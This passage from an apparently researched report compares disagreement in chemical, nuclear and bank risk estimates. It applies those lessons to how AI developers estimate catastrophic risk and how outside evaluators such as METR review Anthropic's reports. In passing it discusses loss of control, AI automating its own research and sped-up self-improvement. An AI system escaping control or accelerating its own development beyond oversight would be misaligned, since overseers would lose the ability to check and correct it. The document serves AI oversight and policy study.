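Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams assessed the same ammonia storage site in a project called ASSURANCE. They came from government agencies, research institutes, a university and a consultancy. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and trucks.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe the exercise they organised in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. All seven teams received the same documents, visited the site once, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on some common assumptions. Each team then looked for hazards and calculated the risk in its own way, but also had to analyse a common list of accidents. Six teams estimated probabilities, while the seventh counted how many independent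 failures each accident would require.

| Quantity | Lowest team | Highest team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 270 | 25,000 |
| Yearly chance that a pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 77,000 | 26 |
| Distance at which that rupture could kill | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Radius within which a resident's yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
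| Radius within which it exceeds 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |

Estimates of the risk at a given spot can differ widely even when the radii are similar, as they are in the last row, where they differ by a factor of two. If the zones are treated as circles, one of the five teams with comparable results put the yearly risk at a house 1 km from the plant above 1 in 100,000, while two put it below 1 in a million, the limit Dutch planners used for new plants. The house would have been too close to the plant by three teams' estimates and far enough away by the other two.

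The teams did agree that the plant posed an intolerable risk to the surrounding population as a whole. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, they expected an accident to affect between 20 and 2,000 people, when the acceptable number was 10. But every estimate was over the limit because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the site. In the running example, the estimate of 0.2% is only twice the limit. If the teams' estimates had a tenfold spread centred on 0.2%, they would run from 0.06% to 0.63%, so some teams would pass the developer and others would fail it.

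Many of the differences came from decisions that looked minor. For one feed pipe, the teams analysed lengths from 10 m to 1,000 m. The team that counted only 10 m nevertheless gave the highest chance of a major leak, because it included damage from external impacts. Its figure was 42 times that of the team that counted 50 m. Some teams ignored that equipment stood idle for part of the year, and some took different numbers from the same database. Teams also meant different things by phrases such as "likely event".

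A single team's uncertainty range would not have shown this spread. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's range was much narrower than the differences between the teams' best estimates.

The teams agreed better on which accidents were most and least likely. All six that used probabilities put the rupture of a truck's tank among their least likely events. The seventh counted the failures needed to cause each accident, without considering how rare each failure was. It put the rupture among the most likely events because one or two failures would be enough to cause it.

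### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

Estimates can differ just as widely inside one organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

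The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster. If the engineers' figure had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. Under the managers' figure, it would have been about one in a million. Managers had reasons to prefer a low number, but that does not prove those reasons produced it. The flight record could settle the dispute only because the shuttle flew more than a hundred times.

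NASA had tried a more systematic method in the 1960s called fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The results were so uncertain that NASA began to back away from fault trees at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting them, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator.

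### The 1975 reactor study

The nuclear industry had already failed once to estimate the risk of a reactor disaster. In 1953, the head of statistics at the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed calculating the chance that a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes would cause a disaster. Within eight months, General Electric, which ran the reactors, concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff struggled to imagine every way a reactor could fail, and their records of past failures did not suit the calculations. Bartel adds that the company's statisticians knew too little about reactors and its engineers too little about statistics.

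The first full attempt began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It took 60 people three years and about $4 million. The resulting report is usually known by its number, WASH-1400. The team combined fault trees with event trees, which follow what could happen after an initial failure.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. The estimated chance of an accident at any of those reactors killing at least 1,000 people soon afterwards was 1 in a million a year, which the summary compared with the chance of a meteor killing as many people in an American town or city. The summary gave such probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, and described it as unlikely that the team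 had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

The core-melt figure was 1 in 20,000, half the 1 in 10,000 benchmark that American regulators later used for core damage. If it was uncertain by the same factor of five, the true value could have been between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000, a range that includes the benchmark.

No regulatory report had a more searing reception than the Reactor Safety Study, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reviewed the study for a year. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its uncertainty ranges were too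 narrow, but could not say by how much.

The reviewers found errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team might have underestimated the risk by poorly handling common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a fire, disables several safety systems at once. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the team claimed. The team might have overestimated the risk by using many of the regulator's cautious assumptions and by not accounting for the ability of plant staff to improvise, as they had during an accident at the Browns Ferry plant.

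Lewis and colleagues also criticised the statistics and found it very hard to follow any calculation through the report. The study team had received about 90 letters commenting on a draft, but according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission summary, Lewis's group found that staff had evaded some cogent criticisms and left others unacknowledged. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

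The reviewers called the method sound and wanted the Commission to use it more, especially for deciding where to direct research and inspections. They advised against using it to determine absolute probabilities for parts of a reactor unless there was enough data. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

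Two months after the Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. Operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, human errors and events that force a shutdown as important contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The accident did much to restore the study's reputation.

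The accident was better evidence for the study's ranking of dangers than for its probabilities. Assuming American reactors had operated for about 500 reactor-years by then, the chance of a core melt in that time would have been 2.5% at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and 12% at 1 in 4,000. The accident makes the higher rate more plausible, but one event is not enough to settle which is right.

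Experts continued to disagree about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on studies by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed with the Lewis group that the uncertainty ranges were too narrow, by a factor of 13. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft of a new study that updated and extended the work for five plants, and this time it commissioned a peer review.

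### Banks that set their own capital requirements

Unlike the ASSURANCE teams, banks can gain from a low risk estimate. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to decide how much capital each loan needed. The main input was the probability that the borrower would default within a year, and a lower probability reduced the capital required.

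In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the change in Germany using the central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose to use their own models. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the capital a bank had to hold depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others. It had to estimate default probabilities for both kinds.

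This allowed a direct comparison, because a firm could borrow from two banks when only one of them needed less capital if it gave the firm a low probability of default. Both banks were estimating the same quantity, since the probability depends on the firm rather than the loan. For the same firm in the same year, estimates used to set capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than other estimates. At the median, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

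Behn and colleagues also compared the estimates that determined capital with the defaults that followed:

| Reported yearly chance of default | Actual default rate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, as reported | Capital if based on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Almost 10 times higher | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times higher | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times higher | €6.70 | €9.40 |
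| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times higher | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In the second column, "higher" refers to a multiple of the average reported figure. The errors were largest for the loans that appeared safest, where a small cut in the estimate saved the most capital. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirements by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The same banks' estimates for their other loans did not have this downward bias, and the bias continued through the recovery until the data ended in 2012. The unexpectedly high number of defaults in the 2008 financial crisis therefore does not seem to explain it. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans with the lower risk estimates, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower estimates than other banks did for the same firm.

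The bias arose in estimates for new loans. For loans issued in the year after the reform, banks underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than for loans issued in the year before it. Estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new system, so a supervisor who looked only for sudden cuts in existing estimates would have missed the bias. Behn and colleagues suggest that a bank might, for example, have given less weight to unfavourable information that was hard to verify, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers.

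*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates of 15 large banks in the United States that had shares in the same loans between 2010 and 2013. It measured each bank's estimate against the median for the same loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and a low-capital and a high-capital bank could differ by up to one percentage point in the probability of default. For a typical loan, that difference could produce a 33% change in the amount on which regulators base the capital requirement.

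Plosser and Santos found that the relationship between low capital and low risk estimates remained after they controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics, including its attitude to risk. This is evidence against the explanation that less cautious banks hold less capital and also see less risk, without adjusting their estimates for the regulator. The relationship was also stronger for large loans and for loans to private companies, which have less public information available about them. Low-capital banks' estimates were worse at explaining the interest rates charged on the loans, as one would expect if those estimates left out some of what the banks knew.

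Banks' estimates can also differ without being consistently low. In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine large American banks disagreed substantially about the risk of the same loans, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. These studies can show that estimates were lower where low estimates saved money, but not whether anyone meant to mislead the regulator. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

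A drift of this size could change the result of the running example even if no single input looked wrong. The estimate is the product of 2 attempts, 0.5 percentage points of added success and the 20% of risk that remains after safeguards. If one of these is lowered by 22%, the estimate is 0.156% and the developer still fails, but if all three are, it is 0.095% and the developer passes.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

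The most important difference is that banks eventually find out whether their estimates were right. A bank that has 10,000 loans with a reported default probability of 0.06% expects about six defaults a year, but it will see about 53 if the true rate is 0.53%. A developer that reports a yearly risk of 0.1% when the true risk is 1% will most likely see nothing unusual, because the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% at the reported risk and 90% at the true one. German banks underestimated defaults for years even though supervisors could count them, so it seems more likely that estimates will drift too low where they can't be checked against a count.

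Like AI analysts, reactor analysts lacked records of catastrophes, but they had data on pumps, pipes and valves. AI analysts have some equivalents, such as red-team results and trials with novices, but these cover only a few of the steps that lead to a catastrophe and become less current with each new model. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers do not assemble an AI model from parts that people designed and understand. A failure rate measured in one setting is therefore a weak guide to behaviour in another.

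AI risk estimates also leave more choices to the analyst than bank estimates do. In Germany, the gap between capital requirements and actual losses was wider when banks estimated several inputs themselves than when the regulator fixed all but one. In an estimate of catastrophic AI risk, the analyst may choose every input as well as the structure of the risk model. Economists could detect the banks' bias by comparing different banks' ratings of the same borrower. That comparison is impossible if only the developer estimates the risk from its AI models.

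A limit also creates a different incentive from a capital requirement, under which a bank gains a little from each small reduction in its estimate. The developer in the running example gains nothing by going from 0.2% to 0.15%, but passes if its estimate falls just below 0.1%. The temptation to lower an estimate is therefore strongest for developers slightly above the limit and weak for those far below it. If estimates varied as widely as they did in ASSURANCE, a developer several times over the limit might still find a competent team whose estimate passed.

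AI risk estimates are less likely to drift than banks' estimates were, at least at first. Banks had time to prepare, because regulators published the Basel II framework in 2004 and required banks to use a model internally for three years before it could set their capital requirements. No AI developer appears to be bound by a limit on the probability of catastrophe, so none has had the same reason to learn which assumptions lower an estimate. But this difference may not last long, because the bias in German banks' estimates was already present in loans issued during the first year of the new rules.

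Reviewers would also have far fewer estimates to check. Many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, too many for a supervisor to examine closely. A developer might produce one company-wide estimate a year, and outside experts could check every input. That would help only if the experts could follow the calculation. The Lewis group had a year to examine a single study, with the cooperation of the regulator's staff, and still could not say whether the study's main figure was too high or too low.

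## Reviewing an estimate that falls under the limit

Reviewers may be unable to tell whether an estimate is too high or too low, as the Lewis group found, but they can work out which choices brought it under the limit. They can do this by checking the choices in the order the analyst made them and recalculating the result after each one.

### Seven checks in order

| Check | Document to ask for | Sign of trouble |
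|---|---|---|
| What the analyst counted | Every scenario considered, with the reason for dropping any | A definition of catastrophe that has changed since the last report |
| Baseline | The previous estimate and its inputs | A switch from no AI to competitors' models |
| Steps | The working spreadsheet or code | A new step that an attack could succeed without |
| Experts | The invitation list, the exact questions and each person's answers | Follow-up questions only for people who gave high answers |
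| Safeguard credit | Red-team results and a list of every route to the model | One credit for all attackers, or one that predates a known failure |
| Unit of account | A dated list of models in service, including internal ones | A limit on the company that has become a limit on each model |
| Allowance for missing pathways | The developer's internal review and any list of pathways by outsiders | No allowance, or one chosen after the first result |

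Reviewers should also ask for an unredacted draft. METR (2025), for example, received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on misalignment (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), so it could see what the public version would leave out.

A changed definition may be an improvement, but the developer should report the result under both the old and new definitions. Changes are harder to spot when ratings are given in words. Anthropic's February report called the risk from automated research and development "very low" in one place and "low" in another. ai.rud.is wrote that the rating stayed at "low" in August, which was correct for the second phrase, but a reader who remembered "very low" would have seen an increase.

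Suppose the developer in the running example submits a new estimate of 0.096%, just under the 0.1% limit. The reviewer finds that the analyst has counted only lone actors and added a sixth step that is 80% likely. Restoring the organised groups raises the estimate to 0.16%, and removing the sixth step as well returns it to 0.20%. The estimate is under the limit only if both changes are right, so the developer should have to defend both, and the reviewer does not have to prove either one wrong.

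The reviewer can also calculate how small an error would reverse the result. The new estimate uses 1.2 attempts a year, and 1.25 would bring it to the limit. The difference is one extra attempt every 20 years, which no expert panel could rule out. Lowering the safeguard credit from 80% to just over 79% would have the same effect.

One result just under the limit proves little, because some honest estimates will fall there. Several such results are more suspicious. If honest estimates were spread evenly on a log scale from 0.01% to 1%, only about 2% would fall between 0.09% and 0.1%.

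### METR's review of the February report

Anthropic argued in its February report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with that conclusion but finds that the report did not adequately support it.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the company could no longer use them to rule much out. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which covered every probability below 50%.

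Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, their probabilities could have been anywhere from zero to almost 50%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. A 1% option would still be too coarse for a 0.1% limit, unless the analyst could also show that such a model would cause a catastrophe less than a tenth of the time.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

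METR had seen only summaries of these conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. However, Anthropic looked for misunderstandings only among people whose answers implied high risk, so the follow-up would not have revealed whether any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction. The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, because its most important question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

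Anthropic had shared the questions, so METR could examine their wording. METR also received an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, and it could ask staff questions in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. A reviewer working before release would not have had the evidence from public use. The delay also had a drawback, because neither the report nor the review covered the more capable Mythos Preview.

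### The August report and the redactions

METR had much more access when it examined the August report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so the company lets outside evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked for more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

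This access revealed an estimate just under two. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. It thought its central estimate, slightly below two, was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

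METR also estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving on a combined benchmark score. Its main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With a limit of two, the choice of assumptions would have decided whether the estimate fell under it.

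Readers cannot check METR's overall judgement because Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the redactions covered most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic made them on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress. In its review of the February report, METR had recommended that Anthropic report such measures.

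The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

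### The chemical and biological determination for Mythos 5.1

Another group of outside researchers, who had only the public evidence, examined Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it, but thought this kind of evaluation would probably be too shallow for more powerful models.

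They were most concerned that much of the evidence depended on the judgement of a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had agreed, as many as 63% of similar experts could still have disagreed with them, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The researchers also questioned an automated test on designing RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (short pieces of text), at a cost of about $50. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They recommended giving the model a larger budget and showing how its score changed.

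They found it highly concerning that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks for this model. They wanted one because Anthropic's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence and the company had become less confident in it. Anthropic did arrange an outside assessment of the model's AI research abilities. For that assessment, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of staff, and could test the model for ten business days.

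The outside reviews differ widely in access and independence:

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, automated R&D, February report | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; did neither |
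| METR, automated R&D, August report | Private report, extensive internal data, staff interviews | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence from the accompanying assessment |
| METR, AI research, Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview, the model | Could edit the text, with METR's approval |
| Outside researchers, chemical and biological weapons, Mythos 5.1 | Public evidence only | None apparent |

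The reviewers who had the most evidence could publish the smallest share of it. None of them could recalculate a probability of catastrophe, because Anthropic gives its ratings in words, not numbers.

### Remedies and the choices they remove

A regulator could reduce the number of choices open to a developer, or make those choices easier to see:

| Remedy | Choices it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
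| A regulator fixes scenarios and baselines | Scenarios, baseline | The list goes out of date, and everyone shares its gaps |
| An outsider chooses the panel | Experts and, if the outsider also sets it, the pooling rule | Time, confidentiality and the outsider's own bias |
| The developer publishes the full range | None, but readers can see them | Secrets may leak, and the range may not settle the decision |
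| The limit includes a safety margin | None | Some acceptable models fail |
| Someone compares estimates with later incidents | None at first | Years of waiting and a system for reporting incidents |

If a regulator fixed the scenarios and baseline in the running example at their original options, the lowest estimate an analyst could reach by varying the other choices would rise from 0.001% to 0.0045%. Applying the limit to the whole company as well would raise it to 0.018%. German banks' estimates were further from actual losses when the banks set several inputs themselves, which supports this remedy. But a developer that noticed a danger missing from the regulator's list of scenarios would have no reason to include it, and revising the list could take longer than developing a new model.

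An outside panel would prevent the kind of selective follow-up that METR found. But outsiders have their own leanings, and replacing specialists with superforecasters could lower the running example's estimate from 0.20% to 0.025%. The panel's work can take weeks, and its members would need confidential information about the model, which limits who could take part.

Publication leaves every choice to the developer but lets others challenge those choices. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy good safety practices, and scientists without a financial interest in faster development could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators themselves, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra accepts that some redactions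 are unavoidable.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepted them as a condition of getting it. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Congress could then see the evidence without giving it to competitors, but ordinary readers would still have to trust someone else's reading of it. The running example's estimates run from 0.001% to 0.28%, so even with a complete range, the rule would have to specify which estimate determines whether a developer passes.

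Developers could also commit to their methods in advance. This would stop them from choosing a method because of its result, but they could still commit to a lenient one.

A safety margin allows for honest error. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates of the size of one danger zone differed by up to a factor of ten. If estimates of AI risk had the same spread, centred on the true value, the lowest would be about a third of the true value. A regulator that wanted to keep the true risk below 0.1% could therefore require an estimate below 0.03%. However, a developer with a true risk of 0.05% and an accurate estimate would then fail despite being under the limit. The margin would also do little about deliberate choices, because an analyst who used every alternative that lowers the estimate would get 0.001% and still pass easily.

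Comparing estimates with later events could correct all of the inputs, but only slowly. In the running example, the mean of the experts' answers is 2 attempts a year and the median is 0.9. Two attempts in a single year would be unsurprising under either figure. Ten attempts in five years would cast doubt on the lower figure, because the chance of seeing at least that many at that rate is less than 2%. By then the developer would probably have replaced its models several times, and some attempts might never have become known.

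Safeguard failures are more common than attacks and can prompt a correction to an estimate sooner. Anthropic, for example, restated its February rating after finding the gap in its filters. Outside testing of safeguards would usefully supplement the other remedies. Even if a regulator and an outside panel fixed every other choice in the running example at its original option, a 95% safeguard credit would still lower the estimate to 0.05%.

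### The dispute over using limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want risk estimates to inform decisions without settling them. They recommend that companies define how much risk is too much, use that risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. They think risk thresholds could play a more direct role if the estimates become more reliable, and that regulators should ultimately set them.

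In the running example, an analyst following this advice would work backwards from the 0.1% limit. With 2 attempts a year and an 80% safeguard credit, a model could add at most 0.25 percentage points to the chance of success. The capability threshold would be the test score that corresponds to a success rate of 0.35% per attempt, and the developer's models, at 0.6%, would exceed it. With a 95% credit, the threshold would correspond to 1.1%, and the same models would fall below it. The result still depends on the modelling choices, but the developer makes them before it knows how a particular model will score.

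Capability thresholds also have problems. Companies can reword them, as Anthropic did with its threshold for novel weapons, and the tests for them can become too easy for models, as most of Anthropic's had by February.

SaferAI favours explicit numbers, arguing that they expose disagreements and mistakes that words conceal. In November, for example, METR could compare its own figure of 1.97 with Anthropic's claim because Anthropic had written that the acceleration was below a factor of two.

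The main objection is that readers may mistake a guess for a measurement when it is given as a number such as "0.08%". A developer may also work on lowering the figure instead of learning more about the danger. The US nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary after reviewers found that the study had understated its uncertainty.

Cotra's essay argues that no one can confidently put an upper bound on the risk of loss of control, even for the next few months, because AI that improves AI might suddenly produce far more dangerous systems. Companies' claims about this risk are also too imprecise for anyone to verify. Cotra thinks investigators need to produce much more evidence before auditors can do useful work.

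Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that a phrase such as "very low" rests on the same guesses and sounds just as authoritative, but is harder to prove wrong. That is a good reason to publish the numbers, but a weaker reason to let them determine whether a company may release a model.

The objection also applies more strongly to loss of control than to cyberattacks. Cybersecurity analysts have records of attacks and losses, so they can discover within a few years whether parts of an estimate were too low. Analysts of loss of control have much less data. A regulator could therefore try a numeric limit on cyberattack risk first. For loss of control, it could use capability thresholds and require developers to publish their risk estimates alongside them.
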